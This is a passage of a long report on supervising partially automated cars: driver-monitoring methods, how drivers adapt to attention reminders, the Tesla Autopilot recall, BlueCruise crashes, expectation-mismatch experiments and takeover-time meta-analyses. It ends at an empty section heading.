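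Even a fair comparison on the same roads would measure the car and driver together. Automatic steering and braking could prevent some crashes while inattention caused others, so the total could fall even if inattention was causing crashes. The Drive quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. This fits the concern about long glances, but experienced users probably also drive most of the Autopilot miles, so they would probably have most of the crashes even if experience had no effect.

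A more useful test would compare drivers' glances in the seconds before Autopilot crashes and near-crashes with their glances at ordinary moments on similar roads, also with Autopilot on. If long glances were much more common before the crashes, that would be strong evidence that they add to the danger. The 2019 MIT recordings could not be used for this comparison because they contained no crashes. A company with cabin cameras in a large fleet would be much more likely to have the necessary footage.

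## Attention reminders and how drivers adapt to them

Most cars with partial automation issue an attention reminder when the driver seems to have stopped supervising. The reminder warns that the driver's hands have been off the wheel or eyes off the road for too long, and the car responds more forcefully if the driver ignores it. The driver monitoring system infers attention from something it can measure, since it can't observe attention directly, and drivers soon learn what it measures.

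### How a car infers attention

The simplest method is a torque sensor, which registers the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. It misses a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and it does not monitor the driver's eyes. In a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes but detected torque for a total of only 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

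A touch-sensitive wheel detects contact rather than force, so it can recognise a resting hand. But a driver with one hand on the wheel can still read a phone held in the other.

A camera pointed at the driver's face can estimate head position and gaze direction. Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, divides the driver's view into zones and counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. The NTSB gives the camera's maximum error as 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windscreen. That is accurate enough to distinguish a glance at the road from one at the central touchscreen, but a camera that measures only direction cannot distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight.

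Cameras can also track the eyelids for signs of sleepiness, if the carmaker programs them to. Ford designed the monitor in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E to detect distraction only. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering. No sensor on the market can detect when a driver's mind is wandering while their eyes are on the road.

### From first reminder to lockout

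In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues describe the reminder sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which at the time relied on steering-wheel torque alone. In the silent first stage, a grey icon of hands on a wheel appears on the central screen with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. After up to about 15 seconds, the icon turns red and a short tone sounds. Two tones follow up to ten seconds later and quickly become continuous as the car slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The timing varies with the driver's behaviour and the road, and a few sequences jumped from the first stage straight to lockout.

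Carmakers start with mild warnings to avoid annoying or startling drivers. The slowdown makes a crash less severe if the driver is incapacitated, and the lockout penalizes drivers who ignore warnings. Without a penalty, a driver can keep repeating the lapse, like the San Francisco ride-hailing driver whose car reportedly woke him three times in one trip.

BlueCruise's hands-free mode uses the camera instead. It first alerts drivers when they have looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

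### A month with Autopilot

The most detailed record of how people adapt to reminders is a study by Mueller and colleagues, a joint project of MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation, 12 of them men, received about 90 minutes of training and then drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

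Drivers ended 98 percent of the reminders during the silent first stage. Seventy-two escalated, and 16 of those led to a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts and three others for the remaining four.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
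| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers ended first-stage reminders sooner, but those who had both hands off the wheel took just as long to put one back in week four as in week one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how hard to nudge the wheel rather than from noticing the reminder sooner.

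The researchers also coded what drivers did from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. For first-stage reminders, the share of that time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. Looks away from both the road and the central screen rose by 9 points, and so did activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

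As a side effect, the reminders drew drivers' eyes from the road. Drivers spent 77 percent of their time looking at the road or mirrors before a first-stage reminder but only 56 percent during it, because many looked at the central screen, where the icon appeared. In about half of the cases, they already had a hand on the wheel, so the reminder was close to a false alarm about their hands.

Because the coders examined only the seconds around reminders, the study cannot show whether drivers looked away more over whole trips. Glance data were missing for about a third of the first-stage reminders, partly because of sunglasses and darkness. The study also had no group driving without reminders, so the effect of the reminders is hard to separate from the effect of growing familiarity with Autopilot and the car.

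### Three groups of Volvo drivers

A companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, another partial automation system that relied on torque. Two software updates during the project split the drivers into three groups. The first update kept the automatic steering on more continuously. The second added escalating reminders, with an icon that changed from amber to red and tones that became more urgent.

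The table gives the percentage of highway time that drivers spent on tasks needing their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| Between updates (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

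The first two groups, of ten people each, seem to have started cautiously and grown bolder, but their later figures are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the first group used Pilot Assist for a total of about 60 minutes and the second for about 36. The third group used it for nearly 26 hours over the month, so its figures are more dependable.

That group had the strongest reminders and the most distraction. The reminders may not have caused the distraction, because the researchers had recruited people who did more highway driving and had given them training that emphasised the benefits of automation. Still, the drivers were distracted for a third of the time despite escalating reminders.

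Hands-free driving was much rarer. With Pilot Assist on, it rose from 0.5 to 6.2 percent of the time in the first group and from 1.5 to 2.0 percent in the third, while the second group almost never drove hands-free. IIHS had earlier reported that drivers used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as when driving manually. That result also came from the first group, so it does not independently confirm the newer one.

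### Do reminders train attention?

The fall in escalations could mean that reminders teach people to supervise better. Alexandra Mueller, the Autopilot study's lead author, says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that escalating reminders are very effective in changing behaviour. The driver with 12 lockouts also became quicker to respond. Mueller and colleagues think drivers moved from long lapses to shorter, more frequent ones. That would be an improvement if it reduced the longest glances away from the road, which carry disproportionate risk.

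David Harkey, the institute's president, is less encouraged. He says drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that. If he is right, people learn to satisfy the reminder and then do something else until the next one.

The Autopilot data fit Harkey's account better. The rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 percent, when it should have fallen if drivers had learned to supervise. Drivers also let go of the wheel sooner after each reminder and did more unrelated activities around the time of the reminder. They clearly learned to avoid the penalty. This has some value, because a driver who responds within three seconds is at least awake and within reach of the controls, but the response is weak evidence that the driver would notice a stopped car.

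A safety operator would probably learn the timing at least as quickly, because operators spend many more hours at the task. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders earlier and escalating faster for drivers who keep triggering them, though they say this needs testing. Measuring gaze should also help, because even a driver who only wants to silence a camera-based reminder has to look up, but how much it helps depends on how long the driver must look.

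### The Autopilot recall

Reminders can also fail by never appearing. In 2022, NHTSA said that nine of 11 vehicles in earlier Autopilot crashes showed no alerts until the last minute before the collision, and that four showed none during the final period of Autopilot use, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023). Drivers can also meet a torque requirement without watching the road. NHTSA's account of its Autopilot investigation, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), confirms that drivers crashed despite satisfying Tesla's monitoring criteria.

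NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with ten seconds or more. In a set of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

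These figures are strong evidence that many of the drivers were not watching the road. They don't measure how often Autopilot drivers miss hazards, because the review covered only crashes and so left out drivers who braked in time.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system drivers could use very widely. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and turned off automatic steering when the driver overrode it, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA added that Autopilot's strong control of the car and ease of use invited more confidence from drivers.

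On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about 2.03 million cars, conceding that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed recall query opened* quotes the remedy, which included eventually suspending drivers from using automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to supervise it. A suspension that outlasts the drive is a stronger deterrent than the 2020 Model 3's lockout, which ended with the drive.

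On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened a review of the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and cites concerns from preliminary tests of updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026, Tesla had updated nearly 99 percent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road more after the update.

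### Two BlueCruise crashes

Two crashes in early 2024 showed the limits of camera-based reminders. On February 24, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither its driver nor the car itself braked.

The Ford's monitor recorded the driver's gaze. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. Each look at the road reset the timer, so no alert sounded, and the monitor rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. The car had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he was looking at the screen again within about three seconds of the second warning.

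The NTSB attributed the looks to distraction, probably by the navigation display, and to overreliance on the automation. The driver may never have known about the timer. Drivers can unintentionally defeat a reminder if its rule is loose enough.

On March 3, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing their drivers. The Ford driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone, but the monitor recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. When investigators tested the same model, the camera classified a driver looking at a phone in their line of sight as looking at the road.

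### Stricter alert rules

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, addresses both weaknesses in its October 2025 protocol. To earn a top rating, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, compared with five seconds for Ford. It must also detect phone use and repeated short looks away that add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period. That count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

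In San Antonio, the driver's last three looks at the road were each too short to reset Euro NCAP's count of time spent looking away. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That estimate includes the whole glance away that led to the first warning, most of which came before the 30 seconds began, so the minimum is closer to 10 seconds. Even at that minimum, he was at or above Euro NCAP's limit unless he looked at the road for two seconds earlier in those 30 seconds. It is unclear whether a third warning would have held his attention longer than the second.

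The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and extends the requirement to all new vehicles from July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. In March 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitors that count accumulated short glances, distinguish glances at the road from glances at objects in front of it, and alert drivers soon enough to keep glances away from the road short. It made a similar request to Ford, which said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", Shepardson reports. NHTSA is separately investigating Ford's BlueCruise, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

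## Watching the road without stepping in

In an expectation mismatch, a driver sees a hazard but does not act in time because they expect their own car to deal with it. A gaze camera can confirm that the driver is looking at a stopped car, yet the driver may still not brake. This differs from distraction because the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands may even be on the wheel, and from complacency because the driver has checked the road but misjudged what their car will do. Too much trust can cause both complacency and expectation mismatch, and one person can show both on the same drive, but an attention reminder corrects only the failure to look.

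### The Volvo experiments

The main evidence comes from three test-track experiments that Victor, Tivesten and colleagues reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, but the researchers excluded test drivers and anyone who developed automated driving. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 that drove almost perfectly as it followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a full garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a stationary car. The XC90 was then about three seconds, or 60 metres, from the object.

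In the first experiment, the researchers asked 30 people to supervise the car but told them that it could drive itself for the whole trip and that they should keep their hands off the wheel. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the balloon car appeared. The test car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the balloon, and only one person had started to steer by then. Because of the instructions, these results are weak evidence about people who know that the car depends on their supervision.

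In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual with instructions to supervise continuously, as in normal driving. The 60 in the third had half an hour of training, which most received in a classroom up to two weeks earlier. They were taught that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Everyone received attention reminders, and half of the third group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

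| Preparation | Hands on wheel required | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | No | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | No | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object. The differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. A modest benefit from training or from holding the wheel could easily go undetected in groups of this size, but neither measure came close to preventing the crashes.

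### Looking, noticing and expecting

The reminders did make drivers watch the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers who received them had their eyes on the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reanalysed the videos of the same 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021) and found that all but one watched the road throughout the last two seconds.

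Some of the drivers who crashed had not been watching the road closely. In the third experiment, six of the 16 who crashed glanced away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the object. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the whole half hour and found that about 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Slow responses to reminders and an unusually fixed gaze were also associated with a higher risk of crashing.

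The object had been briefly visible earlier, in a curve, before the lead car hid it again. Victor and colleagues put this first view 14 seconds before the car reached the object, and Pipkorn and colleagues put it at 11. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they did not notice the object until the lead car swerved, although they had been looking towards it in the curve, so any expectation mismatch on their part could have lasted only about three seconds.

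Trust separated the drivers who crashed from the others more clearly than gaze did. On a seven-point scale, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the rest. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 drivers as high-trust, and all 21 crashes were in this group. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. Almost everyone who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

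However, drivers gave these ratings after the event, and those who had done nothing may have rationalized their inaction as trust. Some also said that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. A backup driver was in the car, and the researchers had described the study as one about the experience of autonomous driving, which may have encouraged people to let the car act. No group drove manually, so we cannot tell from the experiments how many of the 21 would have hit the object in an ordinary car.

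### Evidence from other experiments

A larger American experiment found similar hesitation, but in a situation the car could handle. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 people in a modified Infiniti on a closed track in Virginia. In one of two surprise events, the car ahead swerved to reveal another that had braked from 40 to 20 mph. Several drivers looked straight at the slower car and did not brake, later telling the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do". The adaptive cruise control slowed their car, as they had expected, so this is evidence that attentive people wait, but not that they wait too long.

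In the other event, a safety driver in the back seat steered the car partly out of its lane. Across both events, 13 drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when an experimenter intervened. The experiment required some drivers to be texting or watching a video at the time, so distraction may explain some of these cases.

Two simulator studies provide the comparison that the Volvo experiments lacked. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people using partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than people driving manually. They may have been waiting for the car to act or been slower to recognise the hazard. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a more specific test by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), in which adaptive cruise control failed, without warning, to respond when the car ahead braked. Its users braked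 later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. The car controlled the accelerator in both groups, so the difference probably came from what drivers expected the car to do.

Holding the wheel may help drivers more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to brake. In an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel, and more of them then corrected a silent drift out of the lane. Drivers holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way, but they can't feel a failure to brake through it. One user of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, said that if the system jerks the wheel while you are holding it, "you're just gonna automatically disengage".

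### How waiting uses up the time budget

Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017), in *Great expectations*, explain driving through predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect and tries to reduce errors in those predictions. An obstacle looms larger in the driver's view as the car approaches it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more of this looming before acting.

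The delay can also be seen as a decision. On each approach, the operator has to judge whether the car will brake. Stepping in early may spoil a test or draw criticism. Waiting does no harm if the car brakes, but if it does not, the operator has less time to stop.

Suppose a test car normally starts braking three seconds before it would reach an obstacle, but this time it does not. The operator needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The table shows what happens if the operator responds as soon as the usual braking fails to start, and if they wait another half second.

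| Speed | Responds at 3 seconds | Waits another half second |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Stops 6 metres short | Stops less than 1 metre short |
| 35 mph | Stops 3 metres short | Hits the obstacle at 17 mph |
| 45 mph | Hits the obstacle at 15 mph | Hits the obstacle at 29 mph |

Above about 40 mph, an operator who waits for the car's usual braking point has already waited too long to stop.

An operator's confidence that the car will brake should fall quickly once the usual braking point has passed, but waiting is tempting because it has nearly always worked. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman imagines a car that has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row and doubts that any supervisor would be ready to brake quickly at the thousandth. Suppose that in 1,000 approaches, the car brakes on time in 998, more than half a second late in one, and not at all in one. Before the usual braking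 point, the operator can be 99.9 percent confident that the car will brake. Half a second after it, if the car has not braked, only the late success and the failure remain possible, so the chance is one in two. With a crash at stake, those odds do not justify waiting.

### Whether trained operators would wait

The participants in these experiments were not professionals, and the Volvo drivers had just spent half an hour in a car that made few or no mistakes. A safety operator knows that the software is unfinished and has usually seen it fail, so one could object that an operator would not wait to intervene. The Volvo results partly support this objection, since none of the low-trust drivers crashed. Chu and colleagues' finding that Chinese safety drivers preferred to take control also supports it.

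Knowing some of a system's faults does not protect an operator against all of them. Koopman expects supervisors to stay alert to functions that work badly and relax about those that work well. An operator who has seen the car mishandle stop signs will be ready at the next one, but may respond slowly if a software update breaks its previously reliable handling of traffic lights. People may also trust the system in situations it was not built for. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Itoh (2012) in which some drivers who had seen adaptive cruise control slow for cars coming to a stop expected it to brake for one that had already stopped.

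Seeing one failure may not prepare people for a different one. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers did not steer back, and five later hit the bag. However, the car eventually corrected the drift by itself, so the drivers who did nothing may have learned to expect automatic corrections.

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) argues that a safety case for road testing must consider how well supervisors can handle the failures a company expects. To show that its operators do not wait too long to intervene, a company could test how they respond on a track to a rare failure in a function that normally works.

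Russell and colleagues' results suggest that experiencing a surprise event may change drivers' behaviour more than a description of the car's ability does. They told some participants that the car would handle most curves and others that it might struggle with them. On public roads, the first group had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, whatever the car's real ability. The descriptions had no significant effect on how quickly the surprise event ended. After the event, the odds of driving mostly hands-off halved and the share of time drivers spent looking away fell by about three percentage points, even though the researchers had told them there would be no more planned surprises. The drivers completed only five more runs, so the effect may not last through months of uneventful shifts.

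### Takeover rules and displays of the car's intentions

A fixed takeover rule would spare the operator some of this judgement. Some of the drivers who hit the bag in the second Volvo experiment said they had been unsure how they were supposed to act. In the worked example, a company could tell operators to brake if the car has not begun to slow three seconds before it would reach an obstacle. At 45 mph, braking then would be too late, so the company would have to make the car brake earlier, test at lower speeds, or accept that operators will often take over before they can see what the software would do. Neither Victor and colleagues nor Russell and colleagues tested such a rule.

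When an operator takes over early, replaying the car's sensor data through the software afterwards can recover some of the lost evidence. Templeton discusses a similar method in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* for cars that a human drives throughout. Replay can show what the software would have decided at a given moment, but not how the drive would have continued, because the human's actions changed what happened next.

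A display of the car's intentions could give the operator the same information sooner. If the car in the example showed its plan to brake when it was five seconds from an obstacle, an operator at 45 mph who responded as soon as that sign failed to appear would stop about 37 metres short. The display would have to show the plan, because the car may detect an object without braking for it. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Herzberg but did not predict in time that she would cross the car's path. A screen that only marked her as detected might have reassured an operator. If the screen had shown planned braking instead, it would have stayed blank, which an operator could easily overlook.

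The experimental evidence on displays is limited. Russell and colleagues cite modelling by Seppelt and Lee (2015), which suggests that simple feedback at the edge of the driver's vision could help people form accurate expectations of adaptive cruise control. They also cite a simulator study by Banks and Stanton (2016) in which the display confused drivers about whether the automation was on, and nearly a quarter failed to regain control when prompted. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* tested a display with Level 3 automation, but the car alerted participants when they needed to take over and braked if they were too slow, so the study cannot show whether a display would get someone to step in when the automation fails without warning.

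Pipkorn and colleagues suggest repeating the Volvo scenario with a warning as a more direct test. They predict that drivers will respond earlier when the warning comes earlier.

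## Takeover time in simulator studies

Researchers have timed how quickly people take back control from automated cars in well over a hundred experiments, most of them in driving simulators. The results are useful for identifying what slows people down, such as holding a phone. They are less useful for estimating how quickly a safety operator would notice a failure that triggers no alarm, because in nearly all of the experiments an alarm sounds first.

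### A typical experiment

A participant sits in a mock-up car, or at a desk with a gaming wheel and pedals, and practises switching between automated and manual driving for a few minutes. The simulated car then drives itself while the participant plays a game, reads or watches a video. When an obstacle such as a broken-down car blocks the lane ahead, a takeover request sounds, and the participant has to brake or change lanes before the time budget runs out. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 83 papers on takeovers and found that the most common time budget was seven seconds.

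Researchers often stop timing when the participant has turned the steering wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10 percent of the way down. They usually report the mean time for each condition, such as playing a game or not.

Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. In 20 of them, the hazard was a blocked or narrowed lane. Participants received a takeover request in 29 and no request in six, while one paper covered both conditions.

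### The largest meta-analysis

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants in their meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They included only experiments in which people had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and had to respond to a takeover request or a critical event. This gave them 520 mean takeover times, about four per study. Only five of the studies used real cars.

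The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks varied so much. Participants in one experiment braked 0.87 seconds after a bright red stop sign appeared. The longest mean came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2018), in which the car gave people a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the times in three ways. In the within-study analysis, they averaged the differences between pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as with and without a handheld device. Because the rest of the experiment stayed the same, this method gives the best evidence of cause and effect. The table shows the main results.

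| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Larger time budget instead of a smaller one | +1.35 seconds |
| Side task on a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |

Some other effects were just as large but came from five or fewer studies each. People with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert people with no task. Adding sound or vibration to a visual takeover request shortened takeover time by 1.41 seconds.

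The between-study analysis looked for correlations between all 520 means and 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' age and the urgency of the situation. It uses far more data, but experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. For example, takeover requests made people faster when researchers compared conditions with and without a request within the same experiment. Across experiments, however, people took over in 2.75 seconds on average with a request and 2.40 seconds without one, probably because experiments without a request mostly tested partial automation, where participants had to watch the road anyway.

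### Why the effects multiply

To get round this problem, Zhang and colleagues also fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which uses all 520 means but takes account of which study each one came from. It predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time, *T*, in seconds:

ln(*T*) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or higher) − 0.213 (request includes sound) − 0.180 (request includes vibration) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) − 0.466 (high urgency) − 0.219 (medium urgency) + 0.182 (other road users to consider)

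Each item in brackets equals 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues used the logarithm because the mean takeover times have a long tail of slow values, so a log-normal distribution fits them better than a normal one.

The model's coefficients add on a logarithmic scale, so each one multiplies takeover time in seconds. The coefficient for a handheld device is 0.231, so holding one multiplies takeover time by *e* to the power 0.231, or about 1.26. In an urgent Level 3 takeover with a sound alert and a visual task, the model predicts 2.15 seconds with free hands and 2.71 seconds with a device, a difference of 0.56 seconds. If the situation is not urgent, the same 26 percent increase raises the prediction from 3.43 to 4.32 seconds, a difference of 0.89 seconds.

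The delay a phone adds therefore varies. The within-study figure of 1.33 seconds is larger than either of these differences, perhaps because it comes from a small set of experiments, some with generous time budgets. For an urgent failure on a city street, about half a second may be the better estimate of the delay from holding the phone, and looking at it may add a little more.

The differences between studies that the model does not explain have a standard deviation of about 0.37 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.4. A study for which the model predicts 2.15 seconds could easily report 1.5 or 3.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that driving speed, the intensity of the alarm and the participants' fatigue may account for some of this variation.

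### Why people take longer when they have longer

A larger time budget lengthens takeover time about as much as a handheld device does. The device reduces drivers' ability to respond quickly, whereas the larger budget probably reduces their motivation to do so. Zhang and colleagues take this distinction from Summala's review (2000) of braking in ordinary cars, which pointed out that drivers do not always need to react as soon as they can. With time to spare, they check the mirrors or adjust their seating position before taking over.

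McDonald and colleagues estimated that takeover time rises by 0.27 seconds for each extra second of warning, across time budgets from 3 to 30 seconds. Three more seconds of warning would therefore delay the takeover by about 0.8 seconds and give drivers about 2.2 more seconds to brake or steer.

People driving by hand show almost the same pattern. In rear-end emergencies, they respond 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later for each extra second available, so automation is probably not the cause. Motivation may not be the whole explanation either. McDonald and colleagues favour models in which a driver acts once enough evidence of danger has built up. A distant obstacle looms slowly, so this evidence builds slowly, which would delay even a driver trying to respond quickly.

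Individual experiments vary a good deal around this trend. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists several that compared different budgets. Wu and colleagues (2024) recorded means of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, so the increase did not continue beyond the 11-second budget. Huang and Pitts (2022) found almost no difference between budgets of four and seven seconds.

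A slow takeover is therefore weak evidence of inattention unless the driver had a reason to hurry. The overall average of 2.72 seconds also includes both emergencies and unhurried handovers. The average was 2.25 seconds in the high-urgency conditions, where participants had eight seconds or less before a collision or were told to react as fast as possible. These conditions are more like the critical moments a safety operator faces.

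### Where other reviews agree and conflict

Other reviews give similar averages. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found a mean of 2.96 seconds across 25 studies, and Soares and colleagues found an average of 2.6 seconds across 150 mean times from the 36 papers they reviewed. However, the reviews cover many of the same experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

They also agree that side tasks make takeovers worse, especially tasks that occupy the hands. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) combined 51 experiments and found that side tasks were particularly harmful when their demands resembled those of driving. In *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, Shi and Bengler (2022) measured the effects in Level 3 experiments as Cohen's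 *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Having to put something away before taking over had an effect of 0.63. If takeover times have a standard deviation of about one second, that is a delay of about 0.6 seconds, close to the 0.56 seconds that Zhang and colleagues' model gives for a device in an urgent takeover.

The evidence on tasks that leave the hands free is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found a small delay for visual tasks, and Shi and Bengler found that visual tasks had about half the effect of having to put something away. McDonald and colleagues report that many experiments found no significant delay. They suggest that such tasks may matter mainly when the traffic situation is complex and the driver must decide quickly.

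The size of the time-budget effect is in dispute. In Eriksson and Stanton's review, mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a three-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a seven-second budget, an increase of nearly half a second for each extra second of budget. In a meta-regression of 51 studies, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis found an increase of only 1.8 percent per extra second, according to a summary by NRSO, a road-safety group at the National Technical University of Athens. That is about 0.05 seconds on a 2.7-second takeover. Eriksson and Stanton compared simple averages, which also reflect any other differences between the experiments. Regression is meant to separate out those differences, but part of the budget's effect can be attributed to related features, such as urgency. The estimate of 0.27 seconds lies between the two, but it too comes from comparing different experiments.

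Sekadakis and Yannis also found that urgent requests were associated with 36.7 percent longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made people take over faster. The two teams may have defined urgency differently. Zhang and colleagues based their definition mainly on the time before a collision, and their result fits the evidence on time budgets better.

The two teams also disagree about traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that people took about half a second longer when there was other traffic, while Sekadakis and Yannis found that heavier traffic went with faster takeovers. An analysis by Gold and colleagues may reconcile these results. They found that takeovers were slowest at a medium density of about 16 vehicles per kilometre and faster in both lighter and heavier traffic. They suggest that drivers see at once that they have room to change lanes on a nearly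 empty road, or that they have to brake in dense traffic, but need time to decide between the two at medium density. Comparing empty roads with moderate traffic would then show slower takeovers as traffic increased, while comparing moderate with heavy traffic would show faster ones.

Age seems to affect takeover time less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect in six experiments, even though several compared people in their twenties with people around 70. McDonald and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in a side task.

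### Why a mean misleads

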